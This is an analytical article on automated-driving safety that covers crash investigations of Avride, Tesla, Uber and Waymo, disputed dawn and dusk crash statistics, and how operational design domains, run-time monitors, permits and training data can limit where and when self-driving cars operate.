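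The Los Angeles record comes from a city with mild weather and from areas that Waymo chose. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher who compiled the crash data, told the newspaper that automated cars are probably quite a bit safer than human drivers in most conditions, but he limited this to "the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

### Avride in Dallas

In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride, whose automated cars carry Uber passengers, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. One caused a minor injury. The cars changed lanes into or in front of other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in every crash but did not prevent it.

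Most of the crashes happened in Dallas. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that automated cars are newer there than in Austin. The crashes may be concentrated in Dallas because Avride's system failed in an unfamiliar city, or simply because its cars drove most of their miles there. According to The Next Web, Avride and Uber launched their taxi service on 3 December 2025 in a nine-square-mile part of downtown Dallas. The crashes under investigation began that month.

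Suppose 12 of the 16 crashes were in Dallas and the rest were in Austin. If Avride drove 75% of its miles in Dallas, the two cities had the same crash rate. If it drove 90% there, the Dallas rate was a third of the Austin rate, and if it drove 50%, the Dallas rate was three times the Austin rate. Avride has not published the mileage needed to compare the cities. It did say that its incidents have become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The rate could have fallen because the system was learning Dallas or because the software was improving in general.

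The crashes involved lane changes, stopped vehicles and half-blocked lanes, which occur in every large city, so they don't suggest a problem particular to Dallas. Avride's technology had been in development at the Russian company Yandex since 2017. If unfamiliar surroundings had been the main cause, one might expect more failures involving features specific to Dallas, such as its signals or road layouts.

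In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to replace software that could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, the company attributes the defect to certain scenarios in which the system might make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". The report puts the number of incidents between December 2025 and April 2026 at 21 rather than 16, but the difference does not change the general picture.

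According to the recall, the main failure was in planning, though a planner can also choose a bad path because perception gave it the wrong position for another car. The crashes happened inside the area that Avride had chosen, so restricting the system to its declared domain would not have prevented them. The phrase about high confidence matters because a safeguard triggered by low confidence would not have reacted if the software had high confidence when it steered towards another car.

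CBS News reports 14 crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis in Austin between their launch in June 2025 and January 2026, two of them with minor injuries. The mileage is again missing, so nobody outside the company can say whether the crash rate is high.

### Driver assistance on roads with cross traffic

The clearest cases of a system used on roads it wasn't designed for involve Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance package whose Autosteer function keeps the car in its lane. Tesla designed Autosteer for motorway-like roads, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and nobody crosses the carriageway, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

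In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a divided highway in front of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Neither the Tesla nor its driver braked, and the car passed under the trailer, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path. Mobileye, which supplied the camera software, said at the time that its products for preventing rear-end collisions would not cover crossing vehicles until 2018.

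This is close to the problem a country-trained system would have in town, because the road contained a type of encounter that the developers had not prepared Autopilot for. The truck's failure to yield, not the car's software, started the chain of events. But the software then failed to detect the danger, and nothing in the car prevented Autopilot from being used on a road with crossings.

In its main 2017 recommendation, the NTSB addressed that last failure by asking Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards that limit automated control to the conditions they designed it for. In March 2019, before Tesla had done so, a Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, hit a truck crossing a highway in much the same way, killing the car's driver. He had engaged Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. The NTSB listed his inattention and the truck driver's failure to yield as causes, and Tesla's failure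 to restrict the system to suitable roads as a contributing factor.

The second crash suggests that written instructions were a weak way to enforce Autopilot's limits. A driver who can engage the system on a highway with crossings, and sees it steer well for many miles, gets no warning that it can't handle crossing trucks. The driver was still arguably responsible in both cases, because Autopilot is a Level 2 system, Tesla told owners to watch the road, and an attentive driver might have braked.

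In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA concluded that Autosteer's safeguards against misuse were inadequate. A software update added more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver's attention, including when drivers used Autosteer off motorways. The update did not block Autosteer on those roads, so it strengthened driver supervision more than it restricted the system to the roads it was designed for. After further crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened another inquiry in April 2024 into whether it was adequate.

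Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving, raises a different problem, because its declared domain includes city junctions. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into cars running red lights or driving against the direction of traffic with the system engaged. The investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles and listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured.

These incidents could be perception failures, in which the system missed a light or assigned it to the wrong lane, or planning failures, in which it detected the light and went anyway. A rule confining the system to its declared domain would not have prevented either kind. We also can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents. Drivers complained to NHTSA about 44 of the 58, but many other drivers may never have complained, and the number of red lights at which the cars stopped correctly is unknown.

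### Darkness, glare and floodwater

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the path it had recorded for her, so it could not predict that she was about to enter the car's lane. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

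Sensors that do not need daylight had detected the pedestrian, so darkness was not the main cause. The software misclassified her, which then led to a planning failure. The human supervisor, who was the last safeguard, was looking at a phone. Uber had chosen to test on that road at that time of day, so its chosen domain was broader than its software could handle.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone, so it has no lidar to compensate when a camera's view is obscured. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether the system could detect and respond to reduced visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The agency has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. The investigation now includes nine crashes, one of them fatal.

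In poor visibility, the camera may not record enough of an object for the system to detect it, or the system may not detect that its view has become poor and so fail to warn the driver to take over. NHTSA's inquiry covers both, since it examines how the system detects poor visibility and responds to it. The second failure is easier to address with a restriction, because a car that detects its poor view can slow down or hand over control even if its cameras can't see through fog. Nine crashes are far too few to estimate how much worse the system performs in bad light, especially without the mileage driven in those conditions.

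Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, but they had trouble with flooded roads in 2026. The *Dallas Observer* reports that on 20 April an unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph. In May, the company recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, added weather-related operating restrictions and updated its maps. Videos then showed two more cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. Waymo suspended its service in Dallas, Houston, Austin and three other cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee.

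The first failure was probably in perception, because still water can look like wet asphalt and its depth is hard to see. The recall mainly restricted where and when the cars could drive. But a restriction based on weather reports or maps only works if someone knows where the flood is, and a sudden storm can fill an underpass before the map is updated. That may be why Waymo had to suspend the service altogether. The suspension was crude because it also kept cars off many dry streets, but it was the only one of the three measures that did not depend on recognising the water.

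Self-driving cars can also have trouble with ordinary objects that look unfamiliar. A video from Dallas appears to show a Waymo running a red light, and the company said the light was heavily dimmed. CBS News reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because their software let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Both cases suggest perception errors, although a car can also detect a chain and still plan a path through it. Waymo's cars "keep encountering new and unexpected situations" as the company spreads to 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

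Waymo has sometimes suspended service before crashes accumulated. In May 2026 it paused freeway trips in Phoenix and elsewhere to fix how its cars handled construction sites, and *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found no related incidents in the federal data for the city. A domain limit should work this way, but without such crashes, the crash record can't show whether the pause was necessary.

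### The disputed finding on dawn and dusk

A widely quoted study suggests that automated cars have particular difficulty in low light. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, *Nature Communications*, 2024) compared 548 crashes of automated cars with crashes of human-driven cars in similar circumstances. It found that automated cars did better in most conditions, but that their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven cars at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as high when turning.

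A low sun dazzles cameras and casts long shadows, so an effect of this kind is plausible, but the figure is based on few crashes. According to the paper's supplement, 2.55% of the automated-vehicle crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of the 35,133 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The simple odds ratio before matching is therefore about 0.5. Matching can legitimately reverse a comparison if the two groups differ in other ways. But when it changes the result tenfold on the basis of 14 crashes, a few unusual cases or choices in the matching could account for much of the change.

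The method also uses only crash records, with no data on safe trips. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes by day and 5 at dusk, while automated cars covering the same miles have 20 by day and 3 at dusk. The automated cars are safer at both times, but dusk accounts for a larger share of their crashes, so the odds ratio is (3/20) ÷ (5/100) = 3. An odds ratio of 5.25 could likewise mean that automation reduces crashes less at dusk than by day, not that it is more dangerous than a human driver.

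Crash counts also depend on exposure, meaning how much the cars drive in each condition. If a company tests its cars at dusk more than people normally drive then, a larger share of its crashes will happen at dusk even if the sensors work properly. Abdel-Aty and Ding write in the supplement that a direct comparison of automated and human accidents is "still not viable" because the exposure is so unbalanced. The crash definitions differ as well. Their table for California in 2022 has 150 automated accidents in 6 million miles, or about 25 per million, but these include very minor contacts. The table for human drivers counts only crashes with injuries or deaths, and the rate works out at about 0.5 per million miles. The rate shown in the table is 0.05, which is too low by a factor of ten.

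In the same supplement, human drivers had higher accident rates than automated cars on highways, at intersections and on streets, but about the same rate on rural roads. This might mean that systems developed mostly in cities lose their advantage in the country, the reverse of the mismatch considered here. The unequal exposure makes this only weak evidence. There is even less data for country roads at night, since only about 2 of the 548 automated crashes happened in the dark without street lighting.

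## Limiting where and when the system may drive

Tesla's Autopilot crashes on roads with cross traffic showed that a limit achieves little when it exists mainly in the owner's manual. An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions in which the system may drive. To enforce it, the developer has to turn each condition into something the car can check and decide what the car does when a check fails.

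### From a list of conditions to a working limit

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts the conditions under which a system may drive into scenery (road types, junctions, tunnels), environmental conditions (weather and light) and dynamic elements (other road users and the car's own speed). For the country-road system, the permitted conditions might be roads outside built-up areas, speed limits up to 60 mph, no traffic lights, dry weather or light rain, sun above the horizon, and few pedestrians. The last condition is unusable until the developer sets a number, such as no more than five pedestrians within 50 metres. Even then, the system will undercount pedestrians if its detector misses some of them.

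A map can enforce most limits on the surroundings in which the system may drive. The software stores a list of permitted road segments and checks the whole planned route against it before the car sets off. This check doesn't rely on the cameras, but the map must be up to date. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that California now lets local officials close areas to automated cars during emergencies. An operator there therefore needs to be able to change the permitted area within minutes.

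Software can use a clock to identify nighttime by calculating sunset for any date and place. A light sensor can also detect darkness caused by storm clouds or tunnels. Cameras are a poor substitute for either. *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (Halin, Piérard and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on simulated camera images to estimate six quantities, including rain, fog and the height of the sun. Some nearly identical images came from very different weather, and every model was overconfident, meaning that the true conditions fell outside its predicted range too often.

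When a check fails, the car needs a fallback. It can ask a human to take over, or it can bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Both take distance:

distance needed = speed × (time to detect the boundary + time to hand over) + braking distance

At 60 mph a car covers 26.8 metres a second. If the driver gets 10 seconds to respond and the car then brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared, it travels 268 metres before braking and another 120 metres before it stops, or 388 metres in total. The system can get that much warning of a village from a map, but not from a camera that first reads the village sign from 100 metres away.

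### What run-time monitors can detect

A run-time monitor checks during the drive whether conditions are still within the system's domain. Many monitors compare the current images with the training images, so they might catch changes that aren't on any map.

In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) monitor a network that labels every pixel of a street scene by adding a part that redraws the input image from the network's internal features. They trained the network on 2,392 synthetic images, all set at dawn. The added part should redraw familiar scenes better than unfamiliar ones, so a poor copy suggests that the car has left its domain.

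The researchers scored each copy in decibels, with higher scores for closer matches. New dawn images mostly scored between 18 and 22, and images from ten other conditions, including night, fog and winter, mostly scored between 13 and 20, so a single image with a score of 19 could belong to either group. Averaging the scores over 50 images separated the two groups perfectly. Collecting 50 images takes 10 seconds at five images a second.

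The perfect separation rests on little data, because the 1,775 dawn test images make only 35 separate runs of 50. With no false alarms in 35 runs, the rule of three still allows a false alarm in up to about 8.6% of runs, or about one every two minutes of driving. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame rate to shorten the 10 seconds each run takes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical and add little new evidence. None of the ten conditions was a new kind of road, so the experiment did not test driving from the country into a town.

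The delay also matters because the car keeps moving during detection and handover. If it slows to 30 mph at the village sign and each step takes 10 seconds, it travels 268 metres before braking and another 30 while braking. It would stop about 300 metres inside the village, possibly after passing a school and a crossing.

A newer method estimates how well a detector is working instead of how unusual the scene is. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) degraded labelled photographs of people in 17 ways, including noise, blur and artificial weather. They recorded how many people a fixed detector found at each confidence threshold and how many false alarms it raised. They then trained a small second network to predict these results from the detector's internal signals for one unlabelled image.

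The predictions were tested on 1,650 photographs, each in 52 versions. The average error in the predicted trade-off between missed people and false alarms was 0.054, compared with 0.128 for always predicting the detector's average behaviour. The researchers then used the predictions to adjust the confidence threshold for each image. The table compares the results with those from a fixed threshold chosen using undegraded images. The combined score, F1, balances the share of people found against the share of detections that are correct.

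| Person detector on degraded photographs | Fixed threshold | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score (F1), average over conditions | 0.641 | 0.660 |
| Share of people found | 51% | 57% |
| False alarms per image | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The best fixed threshold for each condition would have scored 0.662, so the method achieved about 93% of the available improvement. In a car, though, the extra false alarms could cause needless braking, and the detector still missed 43% of the people.

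For an ODD, the estimate may be more useful than the new threshold. A developer could require the car to slow down or stop when the estimated share of people the detector finds drops below, say, 90%. Becker and colleagues did not test such a rule. Their estimate also describes the detector's average performance in similar conditions, so it can't show whether the detector is missing a person in the current image.

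### Why new conditions can escape a monitor

A developer can only test a monitor on conditions that someone has recorded or simulated. Sämann and Gross tried ten kinds of change, and their monitor caught all ten. Even if future changes were drawn at random from the same pool, the monitor could still miss up to 26% of them, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). In practice the draws aren't random, because developers often fail to anticipate the changes that cause trouble and so leave them out of the tests.

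The monitor can also fail to flag a new condition. Thick fog over an empty road makes a smooth grey picture that is easy to redraw, so the monitor may produce a close copy just when the image contains the least information. The results of Sämann and Gross suggest that this risk is real, because the images from outside the domain that were copied more closely tended to be labelled slightly less accurately.

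Becker and colleagues' performance estimates have a similar limit. In fog, the adjusted threshold did slightly worse than the fixed one. In 4 of the 18 conditions, the predicted curves were worse than a constant guess, and the researchers describe the method as least reliable outside the conditions it covers. On real dashcam images with natural changes of scene and time of day, the method beat simple baselines but brought only small practical gains.

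Some changes, such as Manhattan's different rule on turning right at a red light, are not visible in the image, so the system can detect them only with a map. A monitor is still worth adding to a map and a clock because it may detect smoke or a dirty lens. But a permit that relied on the monitor alone would depend on which conditions the monitor's developer happened to test.

### Limits that companies and regulators have used

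UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that lets the driver look away from the road. It allows the function only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. This keeps the car away from most of the people a perception model could miss, regardless of how good the model is. The first version also capped speed at 60 km/h. The cap rose to 130 km/h in 2023, but the road restriction remained. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins its stopping manoeuvre.

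In December 2021, Mercedes became the first carmaker to meet the requirements, with a system called Drive Pilot. The American version had a narrower domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed it only on highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph (California DMV, 2023). The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Mercedes also had to make each owner watch a video about the system before activating it.

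The permit remains valid, but Mercedes has left Drive Pilot out of its renewed S-Class. The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, admits that the system's narrow operating conditions gave customers too little benefit, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Mercedes plans a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h and varied weather but has given no date.

From 2021, a California permit let Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, carry the public without a driver in parts of San Francisco only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph. Late at night the streets have fewer people and cars. If a system errs three times as often in the dark but has a tenth as many dangerous encounters per mile, it crashes 30% as often per mile, provided that it is equally likely to recover from an error. Cruise's cars also had lidar, so darkness presumably impaired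 them less than it would impair a system that relies on cameras. California allowed paid service around the clock in August 2023 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

California DMV (2026) lists the places, hours and speeds approved under driverless permits in force in November 2026. Deployment permits allow service to the public, and test permits cover trials without a safety driver.

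| Company and permit | Place | Hours | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes, deployment (driver takes over on request) | Listed highways | Daytime | 40 mph |
| Nuro, deployment | San Mateo and Santa Clara Counties | All | 25–35 mph |
| Tensor, test | San Jose | All | 45 mph |
| WeRide, test | San Jose and Santa Clara | Daytime | 50 mph |
| AutoMo, test | Parts of San Francisco | All | 35 mph |
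| AutoMo, test | Part of Sunnyvale | 9 a.m.–9 p.m. | 45 mph |

Tensor may test at night in San Jose and WeRide may not, so these limits depend on the company's system or plans, not just on the streets. AutoMo's permitted hours in Sunnyvale do little to prevent driving in the dark. In December the sun sets there before 5 p.m., which still leaves four hours of driving in the dark.

### Tesla's evening cut-off

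Tesla's robotaxis in Austin rely on cameras. When the service began in June 2025, riders could book from 6 a.m. to midnight, but Tesla later moved the evening limit to 10 p.m., according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*. On 3 October 2026, Tesla extended the hours to 11 p.m. When users of X asked why the cars couldn't run later, Elon Musk replied that the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac".

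Darkness alone doesn't explain those hours. The sun sets in Austin at about 7.15 p.m. in early October, so the cars drove in the dark for almost three hours before the old cut-off. On an equally lit street, a kitten is as hard to see at 9 p.m. as at 11 p.m. The cut-off may have reduced total night driving or reflected the size of the fleet. TecnoAndroid's *Tesla Cybercab ad Austin* links the move to 11 p.m. to the arrival of more than 100 new cars. OKDiario's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026) notes that Musk gave no figures and did not say whether the limit depended on the work on pets.

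Tesla has since removed the limit. It moved the limit to midnight later in October, and on 11 November it announced 24-hour service in every city where its robotaxis operate. Tesla did not say in the announcement how many cars run at night or whether all of them run without an employee on board, according to Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026).

Tesla reported that its cars drove 608,130 miles in Dallas without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). But *自駕的士丨特斯拉Robotaxi下月或實現全天候運營*, from the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞, says the service there still stopped at 10 p.m. in September, so few of those miles can have come from the hours that Tesla has now added. The company may have tested at night with employees in the cars, but without the results,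 outsiders can't tell whether the perception problem is solved.

### The newest rules

California finished a major revision of its rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes the department's new power to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it. This gives the department a milder option than suspending a company's permit, which it did to Cruise. Robotaxi companies still need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

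California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a maker of cars or other light vehicles to certify 50,000 automated test miles with a safety driver "throughout the intended operational design domain" before it can apply to deploy. Testing throughout the domain matters more than the mileage, because 50,000 crash-free miles would only show a rate below 60 crashes per million miles, roughly 15 times the human rate of police-reported crashes that Teoh and colleagues found in four cities. A developer whose intended domain is "all roads in the county" can't satisfy the requirement on country roads alone.

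There is no comparable federal limit. NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that these standards should cover more than ordinary driving. He wants makers to identify high-risk conditions in advance and demonstrate what the car does in each, including when its confidence drops.

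European rules rely more on the maker to define the ODD. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, has the maker describe the ODD and requires the system to respond when the car reaches the ODD's limits. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a self-driving feature for particular locations and circumstances, and the government plans to bring the full regulatory framework into force in 2027. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation under which makers of any type of automated driving system would define its ODD and present a documented safety case. This approach can cover far more roads than Regulation 157, but an inspector can more easily verify that a motorway has no pedestrians than assess a maker's argument that its system is safe on village streets.

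### Five tests of a reasonable restriction

A restriction on where or when a system may drive is reasonable if it passes five tests:

1. The system does measurably worse outside the boundary.
2. The car can recognise the boundary early enough to act on it.
3. It has a safe way to stop or hand over control there.
4. The system itself enforces the limit, so that it doesn't depend on people reading the manual.
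5. The harm avoided outweighs the lost use.

The measured loss should be the whole drop in safety, including any part unrelated to training. If a system often fails to detect pedestrians at night, they are in danger whether the cause is a lack of night images in the training data or a lack of light. The system's safety should be compared with that of whoever would drive instead. When nobody has tested the system beyond the boundary, a provisional limit is still sensible, but it should come with a description of the test the system must pass for the limit to be lifted.

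Some limits on driving are enforced, while others are only warnings. Drive Pilot, for example, couldn't operate outside its permitted conditions. Tesla's manuals warn that dim roads can degrade what the cameras capture, Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Such a warning may prompt an owner to pay more attention, but it doesn't keep the system off a dark road.

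### "Daytime only"

A system that relies on cameras can perform much worse at night, especially in rain, as Zhang and colleagues found in their tests. A system with lidar may lose much less performance. According to Digital Trends, Waymo has roughly 4,000 driverless cars that run around the clock. A general ban on automated driving at night would therefore be hard to defend, but a ban on one system with poor night results could be reasonable.

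A daytime-only limit is unusually easy for the car to recognise, because it can calculate sunset years ahead. The exact cutoff is harder to choose. California's public list of permits gives only the word "daytime", without an hour or a light level. In temperate latitudes, ending at sunset leaves about half an hour of twilight as a margin. This cutoff doesn't deal with the last hour before sunset, when a low sun shines straight into a west-facing camera, or with wooded valleys that get dark early. The simplest remedy is to end automated driving at sunset or when the light sensor's reading falls below a set level, whichever comes first.

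If the system may drive only in daylight, driving through a tunnel breaks that rule even at noon. A light sensor reacts only once the car is inside, and if the software waits five seconds to rule out a bridge or a passing shadow, the car travels 134 metres at 60 mph. The developer should mark tunnels on the map and exclude them until the system has passed tests in them. Lit tunnels may need separate tests because their lamps and walls look different from both daytime roads and country roads at night.

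A trip can also outlast daylight. To prevent this, the software can calculate a latest start:

latest start = sunset − planned trip time − allowance for delay − time to stop or hand over

For a 40-minute trip with sunset at 6 p.m., a 10-minute allowance for delay and 5 minutes for a handover, the latest start is 5.05 p.m. If trip times are normally distributed around 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, about one trip in 20 will exceed the 10-minute allowance. An 18-minute allowance reduces this to about one in 700 and moves the latest start to 4.57 p.m. Real delays are less regular than a normal distribution, because a crash ahead can hold up traffic for an hour.

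So the car has to repeat the calculation as it drives. Suppose that at 5.40 p.m. it still has 25 minutes to go. It can't arrive by 5.55, so it should either ask the driver to take over or head for a planned stopping place while there is still light. If it waits until sunset, it could have to look for somewhere to stop on a dark road without a verge.

How much use is lost depends heavily on the season. A commuter near London who leaves work at 5 p.m. for the same trip, with the shorter allowance, can use the system only when sunset is at 5.55 p.m. or later. That rules out the journey home from late October to early March. If the system is only somewhat worse at night, a lower night speed might achieve most of the benefit with less lost use. Suppose the system reliably detects a person in dark clothes at 30 metres, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It can then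 stop in time from about 36 mph, or from about 48 mph if it detects the person at 50 metres. A speed cap doesn't help if the detector misses people at every distance.

### "Country roads only"

The best evidence that these systems perform worse in cities is still only a simulator experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which performance on pedestrians dropped by 13 points. That is enough to justify a provisional limit on a system that nobody has tested in a city, particularly because dangerous encounters are also more frequent there.

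A restriction to country roads needs to define them by what the system's cameras see, because administrative definitions can count a market town as rural. The developer could permit individual road segments based on speed limit, footways, parked cars, junctions and the density of buildings. Most village streets would then be excluded, even where the official map marks them as countryside.

A 30 km country route might include 600 metres through a village. At the invented crash rates used earlier, 0.2 per million km in the country and 60 in the city, those 600 metres would account for 86% of the trip's risk if the village were as dangerous as a city street, and 38% if it were a tenth as dangerous. A rule that allows short stretches outside the domain could therefore leave much of the risk in place.

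California's rules for automated heavy trucks contain an exception of this sort. The trucks may not use local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, except to reach their ODD. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that they must take a direct route, to avoid needless detours through sensitive areas such as residential ones. The exception lets trucks use a depot on a side street. For a country-trained car it would be a mistake, because the car's perception is untested on village streets, and a direct route would only shorten its time there.

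The car should look for a route around the village before setting off. If there is none, a car with a driver can ask them to take over while it is still at least 400 metres from the first houses. If they don't respond, it needs somewhere to stop. Stopping in the lane on a 60 mph road just past a bend could be more dangerous than driving slowly through the village, so the developer should mark lay-bys and other safe stopping places on the map. A car with no driver on board shouldn't accept the trip unless someone can meet it at the village.

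Diversions are harder to handle because a fallen tree can send every car through the village after the trip has begun. The route planner then has to check the diversion as it would a new route and, because it leaves the domain, stop the car at the last suitable place. This would sometimes strand people. If it happened often, the permitted area would probably be too fragmented to be useful.

### Objections to limits, and how far they hold

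When a limit keeps the system from making a trip, a person may drive instead. In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Restricting a system that crashes so much less often than people do could cause more injuries than it prevents.

Whether a limit prevents crashes depends on how often the system would crash where the limit forbids it to drive, and on how many of those trips people still make. Suppose a limit removes a million miles of automated night driving, people drive 700,000 of those miles themselves, and the rest don't happen. At a human rate of 4 crashes per million miles, people would have 2.8 crashes. If the system would have had 6, the limit prevents 3.2. If it would have had 3, the limit prevents 0.2 and eliminates 300,000 miles of travel, which hardly seems worth it. If it would have had 2, the limit causes 0.8 additional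 crashes.

So the objection to limits is strong for a system that has already done well in similar conditions, but much weaker for a country-trained system in a city, because the 68% comes from another system on streets its operator chose. Tsipursky also points out that crash statistics leave out problems such as robotaxis blocking ambulances or bike lanes. Those problems can grow with every street added to the domain, even if the crash rate stays low.

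A system can still learn to drive at night or in town if it isn't allowed to drive itself there, because the limits need not apply to data collection. In California, a company with a permit to test with a safety driver may do so on any public road in the state, while the limits on place and hour apply to driverless operation. Developers can also run the software while a person drives, without letting it control the car, and compare its choices with the driver's. Supervised driving, test tracks and simulators are better for learning how the system recovers from its own mistakes. Learning may well be slower under these limits, but some delay is justified because the people on the street haven't agreed to take part in the system's training.

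Mercedes's experience supports a different complaint, that a narrow domain can make a safe product fail commercially. According to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, American customers paid $2,500 a year for Drive Pilot, which worked only on certain highways, in clear daylight and at low speed. Mercedes is now focusing on a Level 2 assistant that also works in cities but requires constant supervision. If this is typical, strict limits on automated driving could push makers towards systems that work in more places but rely on a human as the last safeguard. That safeguard failed in several of the Autopilot crashes.

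The limits weren't the only cause, however. Jacobs also reports high costs and the loss of the lidar supplier. *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*, in auto motor und sport, adds that the old computer had no spare capacity for speeds above 95 km/h, so Mercedes couldn't have widened the domain much even with permission. The better response to the complaint is to apply the same tests to driver assistance. A Level 2 system that performs badly on village streets should not switch on there, regardless of the warnings in its manual.

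## Limiting the training data: should a daytime system learn from night images?

Limiting a self-driving car to daytime doesn't determine whether its developer should train it on night images. "Excluding night data" can mean leaving night images out of training, leaving them out of the tests, or forbidding the car to drive at night, and a developer can do any one of these without the others.

| Night images in training | Night images in tests | Night driving allowed | Why a developer might choose this |
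|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The car will certainly be parked before dark |
| No | Yes | No | To find out how a day-trained car copes if a delay keeps it out after sunset |
| Yes | No | No | To make daytime perception sturdier in deep shade |
| Yes | Yes | No | To prepare the car for a late stop and measure the result |
| No | Yes | Yes | A lidar system trained by day has passed its night tests |
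| Yes | No | Yes | No good reason |

Allowing night driving without night tests is the only clearly unreasonable combination, because training on night images doesn't show how many people the car fails to detect in the dark.

The mix of test images can also affect which model a developer picks. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, trained one detector on 5,000 daytime images from BDD100K and another on 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night images. On a test set of 1,000 daytime and 100 night images, the day-only detector scored slightly higher, with a mean average precision of 46.7 compared with 46.2. After they added more night images to the test set, the mixed detector scored higher, with 44.3 compared with 42.7. The test with few night images is closer to actual use for a car confined to daylight,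 but it would lead a developer to pick the wrong model for a car that drives day and night.

### Matching the data to the intended domain

One view is that a developer should derive the training data from the system's operational design domain (ODD). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out this approach in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS is voluntary guidance for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

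Under AMLAS, developers write requirements for four properties of their data. Relevance is how closely the data must match the intended domain. Completeness is how fully the data covers the variation in that domain. Accuracy mostly concerns the labels, such as which edge of a half-hidden pedestrian an annotator should mark. Balance is the distribution of examples. To show why balance matters, the guidance cites a model for predicting kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too.

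As an example of completeness, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that if a vehicle is to operate at all times of day, developers should collect images in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting. By the same reasoning, developers of a daytime car for country roads might collect images in high sun, low sun, heavy cloud, dense woodland and any tunnels on the permitted routes.

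Under AMLAS, the developer specifies how closely the data must match the domain, and doesn't have to delete night images. Some of its examples do exclude data. A model for British hospitals, for instance, should learn only from the types of X-ray machine used there, because other machines process images differently and leave different traces. A developer could write a similar rule against night images, but would have to justify in writing that the remaining data is sufficient to meet the safety requirements. That would be hard if the car is required to stop safely when a delay keeps it on the road after sunset.

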